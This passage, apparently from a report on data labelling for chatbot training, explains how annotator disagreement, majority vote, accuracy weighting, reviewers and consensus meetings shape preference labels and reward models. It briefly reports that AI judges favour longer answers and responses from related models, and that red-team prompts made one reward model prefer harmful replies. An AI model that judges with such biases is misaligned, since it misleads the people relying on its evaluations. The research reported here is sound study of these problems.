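A high β keeps the chatbot's answers close to those the starting model tended to give, so it does not guarantee fair shares. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias toward the starting model remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

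### The Borda count

The formula for the gap works when each response appears in only one kind of comparison. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at once, so a response's single score had to fit its comparisons with as many as eight others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when a score must fit several comparisons and annotators differ in ways the reward model can't observe. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following.

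The scores a reward model learns provably put responses in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often voters prefer each one to the alternatives, averaged across those alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose a user asks how to fast for three days, and the lab has three responses: direct advice, advice with warnings, and a refusal. Sixty percent of the annotators rank direct advice first, then warnings, then refusal. The other 40% rank warnings first, then refusal, then direct advice. The table shows how often each response would win.

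| Response | Against direct advice | Against warnings | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Advice with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Direct advice would beat either alternative in a straight vote, but advice with warnings has the highest average and gets the highest score, about 0.3 above direct advice when the logistic model is fitted to these shares. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each response, it would end up adding warnings about 95% of the time. If the lab had left out the refusal, the chatbot would give direct advice 98% of the time, even though the annotators' preferences would be the same. The lab's choice of which responses to show annotators can therefore decide which one the chatbot usually gives.

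Advice with warnings may well be the better result here, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But the lab would have reached it without choosing a Borda count, and probably without knowing that its annotators disagreed.

A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want direct advice pretended to prefer refusals to warnings, the averages would become 60% for direct advice, 50% for refusals and 40% for warnings, so direct advice would win. With one label per item, the lab could not check their answers against another annotator's. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive in theory but do not report any annotators acting on it.

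Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and badly harms the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone, however many labels the lab collects. The learned order does match the average benefit if individual differences are well-behaved random noise that affects every response equally. The researchers also warn that giving extra weight to strong preferences can be dangerous, because some people with extreme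 preferences want harmful things.

The researchers then tested a real case of hidden context. Anthropic's public preference data has one part in which annotators chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction the annotator followed for each label. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving and paired each with a safe response and a harmful one. The model trained on both parts scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response, so a lab couldn't simply have used it instead.

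### When annotators' preferences diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examines what single labeling hides, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those that NVIDIA left out of its public release because of high disagreement, with three to five annotators per pair. MultiPref's annotators compared the two responses directly, whereas HelpSteer2's scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores.

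A pair of responses counted as diverging if annotators chose different winners, excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The split was strong on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that each response had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it.

The 39% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because four people have more chances to disagree than two. If 84% of annotators chose one label and 16% chose the other on every item, two annotators would agree 73% of the time, as in OpenAI's early projects, but four would all agree on only half the items.

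To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
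| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Ambiguous prompts were another cause. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other imitated the server's command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

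Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, though errors played a part in up to a quarter of the disagreements. Their conclusion is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. An annotator who chose the shorter of two answers may have done so because of a detail in it or because they were in a hurry, even when the other answer was seven times as long and length seems the obvious explanation. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the categories (a kappa of just under 0.6), and with samples of this size, a figure like 38% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

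The researchers also tested whether reward models can detect disagreement among annotators. They trained some models on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The scores for the two responses in a divisive pair were not close together, contrary to the theory above. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels to predict scores on the five-point scale, put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly split. Two larger public reward models also scored one response much higher than the other in divisive pairs.

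Using every label did not solve the problem. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, it lowered the average predicted probability of the response the model scored higher from 79% to 67%, but the model's predictions were about as decisive on divisive pairs. If a researcher took one strongly split pair and one other pair at random and guessed that the split pair had the smaller gap, they would be right only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

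The theory assumes that the reward model can predict from the text which pairs people will disagree on. With roughly 10,000 training pairs, these models may have learned only broad tendencies, such as how much detail annotators like on average. In that case, the gap reflects average taste across many pairs rather than how people split on that particular pair. This also limits the statistical case for single labels, since a reward model that could in principle learn where people disagree may not do so.

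Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models ranked a pair of responses that strongly split annotators as the more divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time, and they picked the preferred response about as accurately as before. Their divisiveness rankings are still too unreliable to replace a second annotator. The models also needed several labels per item for training, so a lab would have to collect multiple labels for at least part of its data.

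On MultiPref, an AI judge declared a winner about as often when annotators were strongly split (76% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When annotators disagreed about pairs in which one response complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Zhang and colleagues then used one of their own models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge rated compliance higher every time. A lab that has its models refuse whenever some users would object would lose points on each of these prompts, so the researchers recommend removing them from tests of general ability.

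## Counting votes and weighting annotators

When annotators disagree about an item's label, the simplest way to choose one is majority vote. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and the other votes are usually ignored in training. Majority vote is a form of aggregation, the general term for combining several people's labels into one. Other methods estimate each annotator's accuracy and give some votes more weight than others. Both approaches work well when an item has a right answer and annotators make unrelated mistakes. When annotators disagree because they want different things, weighting can wrongly rate those in the minority as inaccurate.

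### Majority vote in vendors' software

Scale AI's *Pipelines*, a manual page for the company's Rapid labeling service, describes a "consensus pipeline" in which three annotators answer independently and software combines their responses into one. The page doesn't specify the rule for combining them. Customers can change the number of annotators or add a reviewer to check the combined answer. In production batches, they can also see each annotator's response, so a lab could see where annotators disagreed. A separate "collection pipeline", still in beta, returns all three responses without merging them.

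Snorkel AI sells data-labeling software. Its *Manage batches and commit ground truth* lists majority vote as the only supported way to aggregate annotations, and presents it as protection against any one annotator's bias. In an example from the company's *Aggregate annotations*, six annotators choose class A and four choose class B, so the item gets label A, just as it would after a 10-to-0 vote.

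Counting votes also requires a rule for ties. For ordinary labels, Snorkel's software picks one of the tied answers at random. When annotators mark passages in a text, it counts votes character by character and leaves tied characters unmarked to reduce false positives. That is sensible when annotators disagree about whether to include a stray space at the end of a name. A lab looking for dangerous content might want the opposite rule, since it may prefer a false alarm to a miss.

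Amazon's labeling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, uses different rules for different tasks. The table shows the defaults from Amazon's manual page *Annotation consolidation*.

| Task | Workers per item | How the software combines their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | 3 | Weights workers by estimated accuracy |
| Classifying images | 3 | Weights workers by estimated accuracy |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 5 | Averages the most similar boxes |
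| Labeling each pixel of an image | 3 | Counts votes per pixel, then smooths the result |
| Marking names and other entities in text | 3 | Takes the most common label, breaking ties at random |

A lab could treat a preference pair as a Ground Truth classification task with two labels, "first response better" and "second response better". But Amazon closed Ground Truth to new customers on July 30, 2026, and plans no new features, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Existing customers also lost one source of workers when Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, according to its *FAQs* (2026). Mechanical Turk had supplied most of Anthropic's early preference data.

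### When more votes help

Suppose an odd number of annotators, H, choose between two labels. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, use the standard formula for the chance that the majority is right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(H, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(H − i), summed from i = (H + 1)/2 to i = H

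C(H, i) is the number of ways to choose i annotators out of H. With three annotators, the formula reduces to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. If each is right 70% of the time, that gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. If each is right 40% of the time, it gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, so the vote does worse than a single annotator.

| Each annotator right | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
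|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

If annotators are each right 70% of the time, going from one vote to three raises the accuracy of the majority label by 8.4 percentage points, and going from three to five raises it by another 5.3. Adding only a second vote doesn't improve accuracy, because if the two annotators agree, the label is the same as either would have given alone, and if they disagree, a random tie-break amounts to picking one of them.

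AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* advised that more workers can improve labels on complex jobs but may make no difference on simple ones. This advice fits the table if annotators are right more often than not. On items hard enough to mislead most annotators, extra votes make a wrong label more likely.

Annotators often make the same mistakes, but the formula assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose that 20% of items contain a trap that catches 90% of people, and that annotators are right 85% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of three raises it to only 75.7% and a vote of nine to 79.6%. More votes can't raise it above 80%, because the majority falls for nearly every trap. Anthropic's crowdworkers had a weakness of this kind, often preferring answers with web links that didn't work. More votes from the same pool could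 have strengthened that preference.

The arithmetic is the same if p is the share of people who hold an opinion. When 70% of annotators prefer blunt feedback, a three-person vote favors bluntness on 78.4% of items. A reward model trained on single labels would learn a score gap of about 0.85 from the 70/30 split. With voted labels, it would learn a gap of about 1.29, and later training would exaggerate that further. Switching from one label per item to a three-person vote therefore reduces random error but also shrinks the minority's share of the labels.

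Purificato and colleagues also worked out when majority vote is the best possible rule. No other rule beats it if all annotators have the same error rate, that rate is below 50% and equal for both labels, and the rarer label's share of items is larger than the error rate. They compared majority vote with a rule they call an "oracle" because it uses the true error rates and the true share of each label, which a company rarely knows.

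Safety labels can easily fail this condition. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe and annotators are wrong 10% of the time. If two out of three call a response unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe is only about 32%, because safe responses are so common that two mistaken votes on a safe response are more likely than two correct votes on an unsafe one. If all three call it unsafe, the chance is about 97%. For preference pairs, a lab can shuffle the order of the responses so that neither label is rare. Majority vote is then hard to improve on unless some annotators are more accurate than others.

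### Estimating who is accurate

Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the annotators err independently, the two explanations compare as follows:

- A is correct, so the first annotator is right and the others are both wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- B is correct, so the first annotator is wrong and the others are both right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

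The probability of A is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although B won the vote. Adding up the annotators' accuracies would still favor B, by 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6) to 0.9. The correct weight for an annotator with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for the first annotator and 0.4 for each of the others. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one.

A company usually lacks the answer key that it would need to measure accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate annotators' error rates and the correct labels together. They were interested in errors in patients' medical records, and in one example five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Their method, now called Dawid-Skene, has four steps:

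1. Guess the label of every item, for example from the share of votes. If two out of three annotators chose A, the item starts with a 67% probability of A.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's error rates. The method keeps a separate rate for each true label, so an annotator can be good at recognizing safe responses and bad at recognizing unsafe ones.
3. Use the error rates, and how common each label seems to be, to recalculate the probabilities for every item.
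4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the probability that an item's true label is t is proportional to

π(t) × e₁(t, y₁) × e₂(t, y₂) × …

where π(t) is the estimated share of items with label t, y₁ is the first annotator's answer, and e₁(t, y₁) is how often that annotator gives this answer when t is correct. Statisticians call the third step "expectation" and the second "maximization", and the whole procedure expectation maximization. Each round fits the observed labels at least as well as the last, though the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one overall.

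Ground Truth's weighted method is a variant of Dawid-Skene. According to the code in AWS's *Understanding Annotation Consolidation*, it starts with every worker's accuracy set to 70% and runs for at most 20 rounds.

### The three radiologists

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) clearly shows the effect of the rounds in a medical case. Three radiologists independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Nobody knew which men had it. At least two radiologists saw thickening in 76 men, so Walter and Irwig first treated those 76 as the true cases. The table compares the radiologists' error rates under that first guess with the final estimates.

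| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, first guess | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Cases missed, final estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, first guess | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, final estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The miss rates rise because a majority vote counts a lone finding as a false alarm and the other two radiologists as correct, even when the man has the condition. Dawid-Skene instead estimates the chance that he has it. In the final estimates, that chance is about 27% if only Radiologist 1 flagged him and about 6% if only Radiologist 2 did.

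None of these probabilities is high enough to overturn a vote, so a company that had to assign each man a single label would get the same labels from Dawid-Skene as from counting. Dawid-Skene also provides a measure of confidence, which the company could use to decide which X-rays to review again. The estimates are rough because true cases were rare. The standard error of Radiologist 2's miss rate is 17 percentage points, so chance alone could explain why it differs from the other two radiologists' rates.

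Three is also the smallest fixed panel for which the method works without extra assumptions. With two possible labels, the method must estimate two error rates for each annotator and the share of positive items. For three annotators, that makes seven quantities, and their answers provide seven independent counts (the eight possible patterns of answers, less one because the total is known). Two annotators provide only three counts for five quantities. The method can't be used on a dataset with one label per item.

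### How much weighting improves labels

Amazon researchers tested their method on 302 photographs of birds whose species they already knew. Five workers labeled each photograph. To test panels of one to five workers, the researchers drew that many of each photograph's labels at random, combined them, and compared the result with the correct species. They repeated this 20 times for each panel size.

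AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* reports that the weighted method with two workers made 20% fewer errors than a single worker. Majority vote with two workers was about as accurate as one worker, as expected. The weighted method did better because, when two workers disagreed, it gave more weight to the one who tended to agree with more of the other workers.

With all five workers, the weighted method lost nearly all of its advantage. In the run Amazon describes in detail, it got 273 photographs right and majority vote got 272. Both were wrong on the same 28, which were among the hardest, such as parrots that looked like sparrows or canaries. Amazon attributes the small difference to an easy dataset, and expects weighting to help most on difficult tasks with workers of varying skill. That is plausible, but this was one small test by a company promoting its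 own product.

In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which concerns a factual sorting task, Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority vote depended heavily on how much the annotators varied in reliability. When two of the twelve simulated annotators were wrong more often than chance, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the correct labels with five labels per item, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. When mediocre annotators replaced those two, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points, and a simpler rule that weighted votes by reliability did no better than majority vote.

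Estimating each annotator's error rate separately for each label helps when annotators lean toward one answer. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. Only 20% of items belong in category 1, and the first two annotators wrongly assign it to 40% and 30% of category 2 items, respectively. After accounting for these rates, the probability that the majority is right is only 0.11. An annotator who ignores the item and picks category 1 nine times out of ten has no effect on the result. One who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the method can reverse the answers, but with too many such annotators it can't distinguish those who are right from those who are wrong.

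Later variants include GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty, and MACE, which is designed to detect annotators who answer without trying. More complicated methods need more data.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such models can perform poorly when each item has few labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses eleven language models as annotators, favors majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators because the more complex models overfit noise. Both approaches are still used as baselines, for example in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026).

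### Weighting preferences

Birds and X-rays have correct labels even when nobody knows them. It is much less clear that preference pairs do, but Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to them in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each pair has a "latent true preference", which they describe as a statistical device rather than the one objectively correct answer. They estimate this preference with Dawid-Skene, drop the pairs that come out as ties, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

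On MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair, weighting raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. A small Llama 3 model trained on the remaining pairs won 46.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, up from 43.7% with the ordinary procedure. Instead of weighting, removing the pairs annotators said they were least confident about gave 45.2%, about half the improvement. With a Qwen model, weighting lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

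Estimates of reliability also depend on having enough labels from each annotator and knowing who gave each one. Some MultiPref annotators received very low scores, mainly because they had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2's records don't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the same position across records as one person's work. They found consistent differences between positions, and the trained models mostly improved. But a score for a position can't show which people were reliable, so some of the improvement may have come from dropping or downweighting contested pairs.

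### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Without an answer key, Dawid-Skene can rate annotators only by how well their labels fit with other people's. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this as "a popularity contest for labels". The main objection to the method is that it gives lower ratings to people who consistently apply a different standard, even if they work carefully.

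Walter and Irwig recognized the problem in 1988. They wrote that Radiologist 2 might have been less accurate, or might have used a different diagnostic strategy despite efforts to standardize the readings. The results would also make sense if the other two radiologists had tended to make the same mistakes. The X-ray readings alone could not show which explanation was right.

For example, suppose 100 annotators label responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and each applies their own standard correctly 95% of the time. Eighty share one standard, and the other 20 share another that gives the opposite answer on a quarter of the items. If Dawid-Skene converges on the larger group's answers as the truth, it will estimate the larger group's accuracy at 95% and the smaller group's at 72.5% (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05). A vote from the smaller group then counts only a third as much as one from the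 larger group. The lower weight applies to every item, including those on which the two standards agree and both groups are equally accurate.

Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy can make the smaller group lose a contested item even when it has the most votes. If two of its members and one member of the larger group label an item, majority vote gives the smaller group's answer, but weighting gives the larger group's answer, with a probability of 0.73. If three annotators were picked at random and made no slips, the smaller group would win about 10% of contested items by majority vote but under 1% with weighting, because it would then need all three votes.

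*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this problem with 150 simulated annotators, also split 80/20, some of whom answered at random part of the time. They labeled 500 items, with five labels per item. As the two groups disagreed on a larger share of items, Dawid-Skene and three related methods still recovered the larger group's opinions but recovered fewer of the smaller group's. This was partly inevitable, since one label can't represent two opposite opinions.

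In the same simulation, disagreement between groups also distorted estimates of individual quality. MACE's estimates of how conscientious each annotator was had a correlation of only 0.58 with the true values, so a company using it could wrongly conclude that it had hired poor annotators. NUTMEG, the researchers' own method, reached 0.81 by estimating a separate correct label for each group. However, it requires the company to know which group each annotator belongs to, and it assumes that members of a group agree whenever they are paying attention, which is rarely true of real groups.

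The objection matters less when the question is factual. If a fifth of annotators consistently mistake another bird for a falcon, giving their labels less weight will usually improve the results. In Coyne's terms, the annotators supply evidence, and it is reasonable to give more weight to better witnesses. But if most annotators believe a common myth, scoring them by agreement will give low scores to the few who know better. A lab can guard against this by including factual gold items.

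Preference labels often reflect both factual judgments and taste, and Dawid-Skene doesn't distinguish a vote against an error from a vote for a shorter answer. A lab could ask about errors separately and weight annotators only on that question, while counting their votes on style and values equally. It would then need another way to decide items where those equal votes are split.

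## Reviewers, experts and discussion between raters

A company can settle a disagreement without a vote, either by appointing a reviewer who checks annotators' work and can overrule it, or by asking the annotators to talk until they agree. One person who notices a mistake can get it corrected even if everyone else missed it, which a vote doesn't allow. But the final label may also depend on who has the most authority or argues most forcefully.

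### One item in Scale AI's pipelines

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response gives a number of days in a single line. The other gives the same number and adds a paragraph about food poisoning. An annotator prefers the short one.

In the standard pipeline of Scale AI's Rapid service, the item then goes to a reviewer, who can approve the annotator's answer or change it. If the reviewer prefers the longer response, the label changes, and the customer receives the reviewer's choice as the "final response". Customers can add more review stages or remove the review.

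In Scale's "generative pipeline", the reviewer can only accept or reject a task, not edit it, and a rejected task automatically goes back to the annotation stage. The reviewer still has a lot of influence. Suppose 40% of annotators write blunt feedback on poems and 60% write gentle feedback, and a reviewer accepts all the blunt answers but only a quarter of the gentle ones. If each rejected task goes to another annotator picked at random, 73% of the accepted answers will be blunt (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25)). If it goes back to the same annotator, that person will probably soon learn what the reviewer accepts.

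Scale AI's *Auditing Evaluations*, a guide to a different product in which people evaluate AI output, describes two further levels of checking. An auditor can approve a task, fix it, or ask the annotator to revise it. The second audit can start only after the first is finished, and the annotator and both auditors must be different people. Annotators can also flag a task and leave a comment for the auditor. In the rice example, the annotator could explain that the extra paragraph didn't answer the question, and the auditor might then leave the label unchanged.

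Companies that audit only a sample of tasks can estimate how often annotators make mistakes, but they can't correct the whole dataset that way. If 10% of labels are wrong and auditors check one task in 20, even perfect auditors will leave 9.5% of the labels wrong.

### Choosing among several annotators' labels

Encord, which sells annotation software, offers a setup in which several people label the same item and a reviewer compares the results. By default, the annotators can't see one another's labels. The reviewer works in one of two modes:

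- In "Determine consensus", the reviewer decides whether enough annotators agree and whether they are right, and marks one annotator's labels as the best. In one of Encord's examples, four people label each item and three must agree.
- In "Review and refine", the reviewer can combine labels from different annotators, edit them, or add new ones.

"Determine consensus" is the reviewer's decision, not a vote. Even if three of the four annotators chose the longer answer about rice, the reviewer could decide that they were wrong. An item without consensus can go to another round or to an archive, and nobody can reopen an archived item. In another of Encord's examples, an expert adds a fifth label in the second round, and expert reviewers see all five.

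Encord's settings also affect how independent the judgments are. By default, someone who is both an annotator and a reviewer can review their own work, which Scale's audit rules forbid. Customers can turn on "Show peer annotations", which lets later annotators see the first annotator's labels before adding their own. Encord presents this as a way to make labels more consistent.

Discussion between raters probably makes their labels more consistent, but it can also make them less accurate. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each is right 70% of the time when working alone. The second and third would each match the first on 58% of items, and a majority vote would be right 78% of the time. If the second and third each copied the first on a random half of the items, their agreement with the first would rise to 79%, but the majority vote would be right only 72% of the time.

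### When a reviewer improves the labels

A reviewer can correct wrong labels but can also spoil right ones. If a is the share of annotators' labels that are right, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong label, and s the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one, then with two possible labels

accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong labels and spoils 5% of right ones would raise accuracy from 70% to 84.5%. The same reviewer would lower accuracy from 95% to about 93%, because in the second case there are many more right labels to spoil. To improve labels that are already 95% accurate, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 3% of the right ones. A company with skilled annotators therefore needs reviewers who are slow to overrule them. By contrast, the former Outlier worker described losing marks on a business task to a reviewer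 without business expertise.

The formula doesn't apply to questions of taste, where no label is right or wrong. Review moves the data on these questions toward the reviewer's preferences, and one reviewer who handles many annotators' work can outweigh most of them. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer blunt feedback and a reviewer who prefers gentle feedback overturns half of the blunt choices, only 30% of the final labels will favor bluntness.

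Expert reviewers are a good choice for questions in their field, but it isn't always obvious which kind of expertise a question needs. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 research papers, reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities will understand a simplified text. A lab that wanted its chatbot to write for those readers would do better to ask them whether they understand the text.

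### Experts and AI reviewers at Scale AI

For its most difficult data, Scale AI hires people with PhD-level knowledge to work on problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. Labs use these problems to train models to reason at length. One expert solves the problem, and a second solves it without seeing the first solution. If they disagree on the answer, they discuss it, and another person makes a final check. At least three people work on every problem.

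Agreement between two experts is much more informative when the second works blind. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and an expert who is wrong is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. If the two give the same answer, it is right 98% of the time. On a question with only two options, a shared answer would be right only 84% of the time, because two experts who are both wrong always match. A company therefore learns more from blind checking of a calculation than of a preference pair, even when the pair has a right answer.

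Scale has also developed AI reviewers, which it calls autoraters. Two models solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the human expert's answer, they debate over several rounds, and a third model gives the verdict. On Scale's most advanced dataset, this system caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model.

The debating models also flagged more correct answers as wrong, by 29 percentage points on average. Scale considers this a worthwhile tradeoff, but its value depends on how many answers are wrong. Half were wrong in the tests, while final reviewers in production had been flagging about 9%. Among 1,000 answers with 90 errors, raising the detection rate from 23% to 82% would catch about 53 more errors. Flagging an extra 29% of the 910 correct answers would add about 264 false alarms, or about five for each extra error caught. That may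 be acceptable if experts recheck the flagged answers, but if the company deletes them, it will lose a lot of good data, probably including many of the hardest problems.

When Scale ran the AI reviewers just before the final human review, the share of answers the final reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. The simplest explanation is that the AI had already caught most of the errors, but the final reviewers may also have checked less carefully because they knew an AI had reviewed the work. Munir and colleagues found that people who check a model's output tend to confirm plausible suggestions, since disagreeing takes more effort. Scale could test this by adding known errors after the AI review and counting how many the final reviewers catch.

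The company also tried giving experts hints while they worked, without revealing the answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with the hints, but 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one. Scale doesn't report how many experts changed a right answer to a wrong one because of a hint.

All these results come from Scale's own tests, which used models from mid-2025. Debate improved error detection by up to 67 percentage points with small open models and by up to 35 with stronger commercial ones. The benefit may therefore be smaller with the much stronger models of 2026, although Scale tested the two groups of models on different problems.

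AI reviewers are harder to trust with preference pairs. Google has published guidance on biases in models that act as judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. These models can favor longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, react to the order of the options, and score responses from related models higher. Zhang and colleagues found that length and format are also among the most common reasons human annotators disagree, so an AI reviewer could settle many of these disagreements the same way every time.

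Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an article on Amazon's research site, Podkopaev (2026) recommends discounting AI judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

### Consensus meetings

Human raters can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the item. In September 2025, a GlobalLogic rater who worked on Google's AI told the Guardian that raters who disagreed had to reach a consensus in meetings, where the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers".

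This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often such bullying happens. But raters have good reasons to give in. Many work under time pressure, and on some projects disagreeing with others lowers their scores. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of US data workers said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. It is hard to keep disagreeing with a confident colleague if nobody has explained the rules properly.

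It is also unclear how much these meetings affect Google's models. In an earlier statement quoted by Android Authority, Google said that raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. If so, bullying a rater would mainly distort Google's measurements of its models' quality. That could still affect the models indirectly, since Google probably uses those measurements to decide what to change.

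A simple calculation shows how much depends on who wins the argument. Suppose two raters choose between two labels, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They are both right with probability p², and they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When they disagree, one of them must be right. If that person wins the argument with probability w, then

accuracy after discussion = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

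The table assumes that each rater is right 70% of the time.

| How often the right rater wins | Accuracy after discussion | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (winning has nothing to do with being right) | 70% | 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% | 100% |
| 30% (the mistaken rater is usually more forceful) | 62% | 100% |

If the more forceful of two raters always wins the discussion, and forceful people are right no more often than others, the agreed labels are no more accurate than a single rater's. The company sees perfect agreement even though the second rater and the meeting it paid for have not improved the labels.

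The company could instead ask a third rater to break the tie without talking to the other two. That amounts to a three-person majority vote, which is right 78% of the time. A discussion is better than a third opinion only if the rater who is right wins more than 70% of the arguments.

### When the better argument wins

Under good conditions, the rater with the right answer often persuades the other. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tested a system that paired online workers who had answered the same question alone and given different answers. The two could challenge each other's reasoning in a chat window for as long as they thought it useful. Either could end the chat by reporting that they had agreed or that agreement was impossible.

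In one task, workers read a sentence and judged whether it supported a claim, such as that a person had lived in a certain place. Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, which showed workers a counterargument that someone else had already written, had raised it by 6.8 points. In the other task, which was based on the word-association game Codenames and had many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

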